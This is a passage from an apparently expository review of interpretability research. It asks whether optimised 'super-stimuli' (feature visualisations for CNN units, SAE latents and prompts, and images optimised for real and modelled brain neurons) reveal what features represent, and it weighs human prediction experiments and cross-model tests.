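How much content a regulariser can add to an image therefore depends on the information built into it. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels contains no information about peppers, so it can only favour some of the patterns that activate the neuron over others, but a generator trained on photographs of peppers can produce an image of one.

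### DeepDream's dogs, eyes and arms

DeepDream strengthens whatever a layer already detects in a photograph, and is best known for filling pictures with dogs and eyes. The constraint that Mordvintsev and colleagues describe is weak. It requires images to have the basic statistics of natural ones, such as correlated neighbouring pixels, but does not specify content such as dogs.

The dogs in DeepDream images came from the network's training data. Mordvintsev and colleagues had trained the network mostly on pictures of animals, and it turned clouds into creatures they called "Pig-Snail" and "Dog-Fish". A network trained on photographs of places produced architectural scenes, though those runs started from noise rather than clouds. ImageNet, a common training set for such networks, has 118 dog categories among its 1,000. With so many animals, it also contains many eyes, which probably explains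 why DeepDream is known for eyes as well as dogs.

The same reasoning applies to Mordvintsev and colleagues' image for the category "dumbbell", which showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The constraint contained nothing about arms either, so the arms must have come from the network, which may never have seen a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Mordvintsev and colleagues treat the image as a way of catching a mistake in training.

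Content that comes from the network can still be irrelevant to the feature. For example, Olah and colleagues used an extra term to make their images differ, and it sometimes added stray eyes even though it contained no information about eyes.

Olah and colleagues also visualised random directions in a layer. In their experience, these often looked interpretable, though less often than single neurons did. One earlier group had found random directions just as meaningful as neurons, while another had found them less so. Either way, a recognisable picture is weak evidence that a direction represents anything in particular.

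### When the constraint is another network

A generator network is a much stronger prior. Nguyen and colleagues, who include its inventors, warn that a powerful prior raises the risk of misleading images. The generator's images for a neuron vary little and resemble the photographs that activate the neuron most. The images may be accurate, or the generator may just tend to produce typical photographs.

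Three of their experiments suggest that the generator's images can reflect what the network learned, even where this conflicts with the generator's own training. In one, they trained a copy of CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels swapped. The generator had learned from ordinary photographs, but the images it produced for this network had the swapped colours. The same generator also produced recognisable images for networks trained on a different set of photographs, showing places, and on videos of human activities.

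In the third experiment, Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. The generator had been trained on a collection with many bird photographs, so it could easily have added a bird. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still included one, which confirmed that the caption didn't depend on a bird being in the image.

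This is good evidence that a generator doesn't always add the usual companions, but it is only one case. The check on the photograph is the most useful part, and it works for any prior. If an optimised image suggests that a feature needs some object, a researcher can remove that object from an ordinary photograph and measure the activation again.

Görgün and colleagues' method gives an image the activation patterns of real photographs, which carries a similar risk. To visualise a neuron, they can use the photographs that activate it most as references. If these all show baseballs, the method may draw a baseball even if the neuron detects only stripes. They try to prevent this by giving more weight to the earlier features that matter most to the neuron, so the picture's reliability depends on how well they estimate which features those are.

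### Networks that need little regularisation

Some networks give recognisable images without any of these constraints. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist adversarial attacks. Adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(u,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_\theta(u+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

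where $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the network's error on an image $u$ of category $y$, and $\delta$ is any change to the image of length at most $\varepsilon$. For each training image, the program first finds the small change that does most harm, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered image correctly.

Engstrom and colleagues optimised images to maximise the activation of units in the layer before the output, starting from noise and from photographs, with no regulariser. For the ordinary network, the results looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting image. For the adversarially trained network, each unit's images showed the same recognisable concept whatever the starting image, and the test photographs that most activated the unit showed that concept too. One unit added stripes to any starting photograph. Regularisers made the ordinary network's images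 more attractive, but its units still showed no clear concepts.

Another of their experiments suggests why. They took two unrelated images and altered one until its activations in that layer nearly matched the other's. In the ordinary network, this hardly changed the image's appearance, but in the adversarially trained network, the activations matched only once the altered image looked like the other one. An ordinary network's activations therefore only loosely constrain an image's appearance, so a regulariser can strongly influence it.

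People who think super-stimuli show what a feature represents can point out that the stripes appeared without a regulariser. Engstrom and colleagues describe these visualisations as "fully based on the model itself". But they also call adversarial training a "human prior", because it teaches the network to ignore small changes that people also ignore. On that reading, researchers still impose a constraint, but they do it during training instead of during the search.

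Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) give some support to the second reading in *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers*. They show that leading methods of adversarial training position the boundaries between categories and limit how sharply the network's output can change around each image. They give examples suggesting that these two effects together are enough to produce recognisable images. If so, smoothing the network would help make the images recognisable, which researchers had previously done by smoothing the images themselves.

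Both readings fit the results, but we can't infer much from either about features in ordinary networks, because adversarial training changes the features. The noise from an ordinary network might even accurately show what the network uses. Engstrom and colleagues cite research suggesting that networks rely on patterns that help predict the category but that people don't recognise. If so, a regulariser that removes the noise also removes part of what the feature responds to.

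### SAE latents in vision models

Recent pictures of SAE latents also range from weakly to strongly constrained. Flovik used only weak constraints for a latent associated with golf balls in the image classifier ResNet-18. The image began as noise, developed circles, and ended with objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Neither the penalties nor the random transformations contain any information about golf balls, so the dimples came from the network.

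The optimised image shows less precisely than a natural photograph which part of the ball this latent responds to. On a photograph of a golf ball, Flovik found that the latent was active across the whole ball, while another responded to the ball's surface texture and two more to parts of the club. The optimised image for the first latent shows roundness and dimples together, so we can't tell from it which of the two the latent responds to. For another latent, Flovik relied on the photographs that activated it most, which showed churches and petrol pumps and suggested that it detects towers.

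*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger prior to study latents from two newer vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. The method starts from a photograph rather than searching for an input. It strengthens or weakens one latent inside the model, then uses a trained decoder to turn the altered internal state back into a picture. The top photographs for one latent showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the same photographs could have indicated a latent for the tail's pose, for a prominent tail or for birds in flight. Strengthening the latent turned the tail bright white and changed little else. A latent in a model of car photographs made the headlights taller and brighter.

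These pictures are easy to compare with the photographs because most of the scene stays the same. They also help slightly in predicting what activates a latent. Gu and colleagues asked the language model GPT-5.6 Terra which of two new photographs would activate a latent more. Adding the altered pictures to examples of high and low activation improved the model's accuracy in seven of eight tests, by at most 1.8 percentage points.

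Like a generator, the decoder could add its own content. Gu and colleagues checked for this by feeding the altered pictures back into the vision model. For latents that describe one patch of an image, the activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. For latents that describe the whole image, the figure was 87.0%. A striking change in the picture therefore doesn't always reflect the intended change in the latent, at least for patches.

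They also found that the network's own features can serve as a regulariser. To strengthen a whole-image latent, they first changed the patches directly along the gradient. Even at low strengths, this changed the lighting of the whole picture and soon ruined it. When they limited the edits to combinations of existing patch latents, the changes were gradual and local, and the target latent reached a higher activation.

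Keeping the regulariser fixed while changing the network can separate their contributions to the image. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that could do this. It trains one dictionary for several vision models, then optimises a separate image for each model to activate the same latent. If each search uses the same regulariser, any consistent difference between the images has to come from the models, but what the images have in common could still come from the regulariser or the models.

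### Fluency penalties and readable prompts

In text, the usual regulariser is a fluency penalty, which doesn't seem to help the search itself. Cardoso and colleagues added fluency penalties to GCG with weights from 0.3 to 9, and the stronger ones lowered the activations.

A penalty could still be useful if it kept the search away from prompts that activate a latent strongly but don't help a reader understand it. To test this, Cardoso and colleagues had their raters compare prompts from plain GCG, GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and ADAPT. GCG's ratings were almost the same with and without the penalty. If anything, the penalty made very high and very low ratings slightly less common. ADAPT's prompts got significantly higher ratings, but ADAPT also uses a different search method and usually reaches higher activations, so its late fluency penalty may not be the reason.

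This is the most direct evidence on the question so far, but the raters saw only prompts optimised with one penalty weight, which may have been too weak to matter for some latents. Suppose a readable prompt has a cross-entropy of 5 and a garbled one has 10. At a weight of 1, the penalty takes 5 more units of activation off the garbled prompt's score. That is half the range of a latent whose dataset maximum is 10, but only a twentieth if the maximum is 100. Most of the rated latents came from the model's last layers, where maxima tend to be high. The raters also agreed only moderately (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), which makes a small benefit hard to detect.

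Graham and colleagues disagree. They expect fluent inputs to be "more revealing of underlying mechanisms", more likely to occur when people use the model, and more likely to show a general pattern. They found that people's ratings of fluency closely follow cross-entropy (a correlation of 0.94), which supports using cross-entropy to measure fluency, but they don't test whether fluent prompts lead to better labels. They also acknowledge that a penalty based on cross-entropy favours generic sentences and repeated words.

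The disagreement arises partly because the searches have different targets. Cardoso and colleagues point out that a model can produce a given behaviour for many reasons, so a search for the behaviour may need extra constraints to find an informative one. A search for a latent already specifies which part of the model should respond. The nonsense about shingles that made "rash" more likely fits this distinction, because that search maximised the probability of an output word rather than a latent's activation.

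Fluency can be useful even if it doesn't make prompts easier to interpret. A researcher who wants to know what will activate a latent in ordinary use has good reason to prefer ordinary text. A fluency limit also removed the optimiser's advantage over the corpus for random directions in Pythia-12B, as described earlier, so it can help rule out some extreme activations that are meaningless.

A fluency penalty can add content in the same way as an image prior. The readable prompt for the Pythia neuron that responds to "for example" is "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example". The words about a frequency may raise the activation, or they may appear only because the language model assigns them high probability. Replacing them with an equally fluent phrase about another topic, such as gardening, would show which explanation is right.

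The risk is greater when a second language model writes part of the prompt. In the refilling variant of EPO, the second model rewrites about 56% of the tokens each time. Keeping the tokens on which the latent is most active preserves some of the evidence about what it responds to. But the latent may be active on one word because of an earlier word, which the second model then replaces. Further rounds of the search can restore the earlier word, but they may leave other words that have no effect on the latent.

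### From pixels to tokens

Unconstrained images and unconstrained prompts fail in different ways because a pixel can change slightly and a token can't. If every pixel value changes by a small amount $\delta$ in whichever direction raises the activation, the activation rises by about

$$\delta\sum_k \left|\frac{\partial a}{\partial u_k}\right|$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the derivatives of the activation with respect to these values have an average size of 0.05. If each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in the direction that raises the activation, the activation rises by about 30 and nobody would see the change. A ten-token prompt has only ten tokens to replace, and a reader can see every replacement.

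Gibberish text is therefore easier to interpret than image noise, which fits the high ratings that GCG's strongest prompts received. A reader can also test a suspicious word by deleting it and measuring the activation again, whereas deleting one pixel from a noise pattern would show almost nothing.

In an example from ADAPT, Cardoso and colleagues maximised two latents at once, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets. This produced "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". The text makes no sense, but "Stark", the surname of a Marvel character, and "magnet" show what each latent responds to. In an optimised image, texture, colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so the cause is harder to pick out.

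This advantage is smaller for latents that respond to a whole passage. A latent for French or for a formal tone may have no single trigger word, in which case many tokens in its optimised prompt each contribute a little to the activation.

Some lessons from DeepDream apply to SAE latents in language models. The training data limit what a search can find, and for a latent this includes the text used to train both the model and the SAE. The starting point can also affect the result, as the choice of photograph does in DeepDream, so a prompt search that starts from a written sentence may keep some of its subject. In both images and text, a search can also pick up things that often appear with the feature's subject in the training data. A latent for dumbbells, for example, might produce prompts about weightlifters.

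A strong natural prior is much less necessary for prompts than for images. Without one, an image search on an ordinary network produces almost nothing a person can use, while an unconstrained prompt with a high activation often contains the trigger words.

Random transformations have no close equivalent in text either, because changing one token may change the meaning of a sentence, while moving a picture by a few pixels leaves its content intact. The nearest substitute may be to put the same prompt after several openings and keep only the words that activate the latent after all of them. This would work best for latents with a few trigger words, since a different opening could legitimately change the activation of a latent that depends on the whole passage.

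## Do super-stimuli help people predict a feature's natural responses?

If an optimised input conveys a feature's meaning, someone who has seen it should be able to tell which new, ordinary inputs activate the feature. Researchers have run this test several times on image classifiers, and super-stimuli have never clearly outperformed photographs. For latents in language models, the human evidence so far consists of ratings rather than predictions.

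### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on features in a network's middle layers, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is a common kind of image classifier.) In each trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs, one that strongly activated a chosen channel of Inception-V1 and one that activated it very little, and had to pick the strongly activating one.

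The clues were 18 reference images at the sides of the screen, nine with very high activations and nine with very low ones. Depending on the trial, these were photographs or images optimised with Olah and colleagues' method. Some trials had no reference images.

Ten people who knew about such networks did this for 45 channels. They chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images, 92% with photographs, and close to the chance level of 50% with neither. With photographs, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster.

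Accuracy in a choice between two options includes lucky guesses. If a participant knows the answer in a share $k$ of trials and guesses in the rest, the accuracy is

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2p - 1$$

On this simple model, participants knew the answer in 64% of trials with optimised images and 84% with photographs.

In a second experiment with 23 people and 80 channels, the gap was wider, with 72% accuracy for optimised images and 91% for photographs. With only one reference image, accuracy was about 65% for an optimised image and 73% for a photograph. The 13 people with no background in the subject did about as well as the experts.

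A weak search can't explain the result, because the optimised images produced activations about ten times as high as the photographs did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the search once activations reached the level the photographs produced, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything.

Some channels also departed from the average. For one, only four of the ten participants were right with optimised images and nine with photographs, but for another these numbers were reversed.

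One objection is that the test favours photographs, because participants had to choose between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. That is reasonable, but photographs can also lead to the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, the unit whose top photographs show baseballs seems to detect stripes. A participant who thought it detected baseballs would still correctly pick the photograph of a baseball.

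### Covering part of a photograph

A follow-up experiment in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this problem. The researchers started with a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over part of it. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

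Optimised images should have an advantage here if they separate causes from companions, as Olah and colleagues argue.

The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and found no such advantage. Accuracy was about 67% with optimised images and 60% with no references. It was 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mix of photographs and optimised images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Always choosing the copy that showed more of the main object would have scored 63%.

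| Test | Optimised images | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, 18 references, first experiment | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Two photographs, 18 references, second experiment | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
| Two photographs, one reference | About 65% | 73% | Not tested |
| One photograph with different parts covered | About 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

The task was hard for everyone. Even the two lead researchers, who had designed it, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. A square of fixed size can miss part of what matters or cover too much, which may have hidden a small advantage for optimised images. The optimised images may still isolate what causes a feature to activate, but if they do, people didn't manage to use that information.

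### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used Inception-V1, a 2014 network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) had more than 1,900 crowd workers make the same choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks. Photographs helped more than optimised images in every network where they compared the two. They note that there is no generally accepted way to optimise images for vision transformers, so the evidence is strongest for convolutional networks.

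One of the nine networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, a kind of training that makes optimised images recognisable without a regulariser. Its optimised images helped people significantly more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped far more.

In all these trials, the photographs to choose between came from the extremes of the unit's range. For two networks, the researchers also tried photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation, still higher than almost everything else in ImageNet. Accuracy fell close to chance when the references were optimised images. It also fell sharply when the references were photographs, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers didn't test optimised images.

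One would expect this if a feature's meaning changes with its activation level, since the references all came from the top of the range or beyond it. The researchers doubt that explanation because each unit's activations tail off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest inputs. But several kinds of input with overlapping activations can also produce a smooth curve. A simpler explanation is that the two photographs differed less in activation, which would make the choice harder even if the feature's meaning stayed the same.

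Human tests are also expensive. The researchers estimate that testing all of Inception-V1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. An SAE for a language model can have millions of latents.

### Ratings of optimised text

The main human study of optimised text is the rating experiment by Cardoso and colleagues, in which three raters scored prompts for 60 latents on this scale:

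| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No pattern that the rater could see |
| 2 | The right general subject, but otherwise unclear |
| 3 | A pattern that makes sense with the explanation, but not from the prompt alone |
| 4 | A clear pattern that differs from the dataset examples, for instance in language |
| 5 | An obvious pattern that closely matches the dataset examples |

The raters' agreement was moderate (0.65 out of 1). For prompts from unconstrained GCG, activation correlated with rating at 0.645, so it accounted for about 42% of the variation in ratings.

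However, the raters could see each latent's explanation and top examples, so they were judging whether the prompt agreed with a known label rather than predicting anything. Someone with only the prompt might have learned much less from it. By definition, a prompt rated 3 would not have been enough on its own.

The scale also can't show that a super-stimulus improves on natural examples, because only a prompt that matches those examples can get a 5. A prompt that revealed a mistake in the label, as happened with the ContextBench latent for celebrities, could get a 4 at most.

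Differences between latents may also explain part of the correlation. A latent for a single common word is easy to activate strongly, and its prompt is easy to recognise. Comparing prompts that activate the same latent weakly and strongly would show whether higher activation itself makes a prompt clearer.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran the closest thing to a prediction test for text, an automated comparison in which natural examples also did better than generated ones.

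### How well natural examples predict activations

For labels drawn from natural text, researchers have automated the prediction test. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a typical version:

1. A language model labels a latent from up to 15 of its top texts.
2. A second copy of the model reads the label, but not those texts.
3. It predicts whether each of 100 other texts activates the latent. Half of them do, at various strengths, and the rest are random texts that don't.

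The latent's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary SAEs averaged about 0.90 in their tests.

A good score can still hide many misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably latents activate on new text that resembles their natural examples. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent and had it write ten similar ones. They then calculated

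$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{number of new texts that activate the latent}}{\text{number of new texts}}$$

No label is involved, so a badly worded label can't lower the result.

They looked most closely at an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer. One known cause of such gaps is that a narrower latent activates instead. For example, a latent for mathematics may stay inactive on a text about algebra because a latent for algebra is active.

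The new texts seem to have been good imitations. In a blind check of 62 texts that had failed to activate their latents, human judges found 79% indistinguishable from the natural examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate their latents.

Ten texts per latent is a small sample, though. A latent that activates on 70% of similar texts would still score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 are probably more reliable than they look. The same latent would score 0.2 or less only about once in 600 tries, so chance is unlikely to explain the worst 23.

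Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. These averages give a rough baseline for super-stimuli, because if a latent fails to activate on 15% of the texts that resemble its own natural examples, even a reader who understands an optimised prompt perfectly will make some wrong predictions. The true baseline may be lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often stayed inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent SAEs.

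### High scores from random networks

Interpretability scores can also be high when there is little for the SAE to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model then used each latent's label to judge whether the words highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the latent. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but the random versions scored lower for small models.

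A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its internal state still depends on which word it has just received. An SAE can therefore find latents for single words, which are easy to label and predict. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models were mostly active on one or a few tokens, while latents in the later layers of trained models were active on a wider variety of tokens. When the researchers gave each word a new random embedding each time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

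Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. Its latents scored about 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

This version is only partly random. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that start, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Training could also freely change the encoder, which determines what texts activate a latent. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

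A high score therefore shows only that the label predicts the latent's activation on the texts in the test. It doesn't show that the model learned the feature in training, that later layers use it, or that the label is precise. For example, if the inactive texts are random, the label "sport" will score well for a latent that is active only on football, because few of those texts will be about other sports.

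Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still find real features in trained models, but that the scores alone can't establish this. A prediction test for super-stimuli would have the same limitation, because an optimised prompt for a single-word latent in a random network would probably contain that word, and a reader could then predict the latent's activations very well.

### A prediction test for language-model latents

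No published study appears to have shown people optimised text for a latent and then asked them to predict the latent's activation on new natural text. Borowski and colleagues' design would carry over easily to this task. Researchers would pick latents at random and show each participant optimised prompts, top dataset excerpts of the same length, both or neither, always without a label. The participant would then choose which of two new sentences activates the latent more. The two sentences should share a topic, so that knowing the latent's general subject isn't enough to choose correctly.

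Some of the active sentences should come from near the dataset maximum and others from the middle and bottom of the range. Other trials could show two versions of one sentence, each missing a different word, and have participants predict which removal lowers the activation more. This would test causes more cleanly than covering part of a photograph, because a word has definite boundaries.

The three views predict different results:

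| View | Expected accuracy with optimised prompts |
|---|---|
| Super-stimuli show what a feature represents | At least as high as with dataset excerpts, and higher when words are removed |
| Super-stimuli exploit a feature's geometry | Little better than with no references, at any activation level |
| A feature's meaning changes with its activation level | High near the dataset maximum and much lower further down |

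Accuracy might also fall at lower activation levels just because the choice is harder. To check this, some participants should see natural excerpts from the same level as the sentences they judge. If those excerpts restore accuracy, the feature's meaning has probably changed. Testing latents from a randomly initialised copy of the model would show how much of the success comes from recognising single words.

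The experiment needn't be large, because with 200 latents and one answer per latent in each condition, a gap like the one between 82% and 92% would be about three times its standard error. A language model could then take the same test on thousands of latents, and researchers could check its answers against the human ones.

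## Do super-stimuli carry over to other measures, other models and real neurons?

Researchers can test a super-stimulus without a human reader by trying it on something that wasn't used in the search for it, whether a different measure of the same model, another model, or a neuron in an animal's brain. The input should have a similar effect there if it captures something real, but not if it exploits a quirk of one network.

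How much such a test proves depends on how often quirks carry over too. Let $R$ mean that the input captures something real, $Q$ that it exploits a quirk, and $T$ that it works in the new setting. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(R\mid T)}{P(Q\mid T)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(Q)}\times\frac{P(T\mid R)}{P(T\mid Q)}$$

As an invented example, suppose 80% of inputs that capture something real carry over. If only 5% of quirks carry over, a success multiplies the odds in favour of $R$ by 16, and a failure divides them by nearly 5. If half of quirks carry over, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and a failure divides them by 2.5.

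Quirks can often carry over between models. In experiments on small networks by Stevinson and colleagues, nearly all adversarial attacks transferred between networks that had arranged their classes in similar ways. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs may share many such weaknesses. A brain has a different structure and history, so when a super-stimulus also works on real neurons, its success is harder to attribute to a shared quirk.

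### Recordings from monkeys and mice

Researchers can't compute a gradient through a living neuron, so they optimise images for it in one of two ways. They can train an artificial network to imitate the neuron, optimise an image on the network, and then show that image to the animal. Or they can show the animal successive batches of images and use the neuron's responses to decide which ones to build on. Xiao and Kreiman compare this to attacking a classifier whose weights are hidden, where the attacker can either practise on a substitute or query the real classifier. Only the method that uses an artificial network tests whether super-stimuli carry over from a model to a real neuron, because the other method runs the search on the neuron itself.

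Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a neural network as a substitute for V4, a middle stage of the primate visual system. Their synthetic images pushed the activity of chosen V4 sites beyond naturally occurring levels, as the network had predicted. They also achieved a good deal of independent control over populations of sites, though they describe the method as "not yet perfect". The independent control matters because a merely bright or busy image would probably raise activity at many sites at once.

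In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) studied V1, the first visual area of the cortex, in five awake mice. On the first day, they showed each mouse 5,000 natural images for half a second each and recorded from more than 2,000 neurons. Overnight, they trained a network to predict the neurons' responses from the images, the mouse's eye position, its pupil size and whether it was running. The network reached 77.8% of the highest accuracy possible given the noise in the recordings.

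They then picked 150 neurons per mouse, used regularised gradient ascent on the network to find the most exciting image for each, and showed those images to the same mice on the following days. All the optimised images had the same average brightness and contrast, so none could excite a neuron more just by being more intense. This is similar to fixing the length of a model's internal state, which limits one of the two ways interference can raise an activation.

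The table shows how the neurons responded to their optimised images and to four kinds of comparison image:

| Comparison image | Neurons that preferred the optimised image | Significant preference for the optimised image | Significant preference for the comparison image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best image for a purely linear model of the neuron | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern (a small patch of stripes) | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
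| Best natural image, cropped to the same size and place | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The same natural image, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

Most of the mouse V1 neurons responded more strongly to the optimised images than to Gabor patterns. According to the standard account, V1 neurons detect edges and stripes at particular angles, so a Gabor pattern should excite them most. The optimised images instead had sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. The best crops from 5,000 new natural images looked strikingly similar to the optimised images, so these shapes weren't just noise that happened to suit the network. The results support the view that a super-stimulus can show what a neuron responds to more clearly than a conventional label does.

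The optimised image's advantage over natural images was less reliable in mouse neurons than the network's results had suggested. In the network, only 1.6% of the 5,000 natural images reached half the optimised image's activation, and 0.04%, or about two images, reached three quarters. This implies that the optimised image produced around 1.3 times the activation of the best natural images. In the mouse, 36 of the 150 neurons did not respond more strongly to the optimised image than to the best crop, including 11 that responded significantly more strongly to the crop. Chance alone would produce about four significant results in that direction, so the network was probably wrong about at least a few neurons.

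Some shortfall is to be expected whenever the search runs on a substitute. If $a(u)$ is the neuron's true response to image $u$ and $e(u)$ is the network's error, the search maximises

$$\hat{a}(u) = a(u) + e(u)$$

The search therefore favours both images that excite the neuron and images whose effect the network overestimates. If two images would each produce a response of 10, and the network predicts 9 for one and 12 for the other, the search picks the second, and the real response falls 2 short of the prediction. Across all the optimised images, the network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the recorded responses. Part of the remaining gap arises because a neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next.

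Walker and colleagues chose neurons that responded reliably and that both their models predicted reasonably well, so carry-over was more likely in these neurons than in others. They also searched only 5,000 natural images, a small set compared with the 1.43 million in ImageNet. Since the best crops already resembled the optimised images, a larger search might have closed much of the gap.

Walker and colleagues used each optimised image as a template and predicted a neuron's response to a picture from how well the picture matched the template. The linear model's best images excited the neurons less but predicted their responses better. The image that excites a neuron most is therefore not always the best guide to its responses across the rest of its range.

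### Images that the neuron itself selects

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used the direct method in alert macaques, recording from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. They evolved images from a generator network with XDream, which Xiao and Kreiman also tested on CaffeNet.

The evolved images activated the neurons more than large numbers of natural images did, so super-stimuli also exist for real neurons. The experiment didn't use a substitute network, so a substitute's errors can't explain the stronger responses. The generator may still have added content to the images, and the comparison covers only the natural images that the researchers had time to show.

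Ponce and colleagues also found that they could predict a neuron's response to a new image from how similar the image was to the evolved ones. A label based on a super-stimulus depends on this kind of carry-over from extreme inputs to ordinary ones. This finding seems to conflict with the mouse result, but the two experiments studied opposite ends of the visual system. Similarity can also mean a match between pixels or between more abstract properties, and comparing abstract properties may suit a late stage better.

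Later, *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021) used the same generator and treated the resulting images as pictures of the information that a cortical site encodes. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, however, points out that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no relation to each other. One neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. This may be because neurons encode smaller features that recur across many objects and that people fail to notice when they look at whole scenes.

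If that explanation is right, a super-stimulus could isolate a feature that no photograph shows on its own. People might have no word for that feature, in which case the neuron's label would stay vague even though the image was accurate.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, address the harder problem of changing the activity of target neurons deep in the brain while leaving nearby ones alone. They start from natural images and alter them, much as Feature Accentuation stays close to a photograph in artificial networks.

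### A face area in a model of the brain

A study of the model TRIBE v2 tests carry-over in a weaker sense, because the researchers compared optimised images with what neuroscientists already know about each brain region. TRIBE v2 uses the internal state of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, to predict the signal that a brain scanner would record at about 20,000 points on the cortex. TRIBE v2 was given no information about which region responds to faces and which to motion, so it could only have learned this from the recordings.

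Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent, in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimised images for seven regions. Maximising one region's predicted activity on its own tended to activate many others as well, because the predictions for nearby regions rise and fall together. They therefore maximised the difference between the target and everything else:

$$A_{\text{target}} - A_{\text{rest}} - \lambda E$$

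Here $A_{\text{target}}$ is the average predicted activity in the target region, and $A_{\text{rest}}$ is the average over the rest of the cortex. The last term is a mild penalty, where $E$ is the sum of the squared strengths of the waves that make up the image and $\lambda$ is a small constant.

For the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces more than to other objects, all five runs produced parts of faces, such as eyes, the ridge of a nose or the outline of a jaw. No generator network was involved, and the penalty contains no information about faces, so the faces must have come from TRIBE v2 and V-JEPA 2. The predicted activity in the face area was:

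| Image | Predicted activity |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image, greyscale | 0.339 |
| Optimised image, colour | 0.343 |

The "about four times" comes from dividing the optimised image's prediction, 0.339, by the photograph's, 0.080. The comparison used only one photograph, and a search through thousands of faces would almost certainly find one with a higher prediction. The ratio also depends on the scale's zero point, which here is an average level of activity. Relative to random noise, the optimised image raises the prediction by 0.359 and the photograph raises it by 0.100, a ratio of 3.6.

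The colour image shows a face under a fine pink and teal texture. Bladon and Bent attribute the texture to the extra freedom that colour gives the search, with three numbers to adjust for every one in greyscale. They think part of the colour image's score comes from directions in V-JEPA 2 that have little to do with faces, so they treat the greyscale score as more faithful. The two scores are almost equal, so a reader couldn't tell from the activation alone which image contained more of the texture. Blurring the texture away and measuring the prediction again would show how much the texture contributed.

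Activation was also a poor guide to which image looked most like a face, since the clearest face didn't have the highest activation among the runs. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing examples by eye from several runs, which makes the images easier to interpret but also lets the researcher's expectations influence the result.

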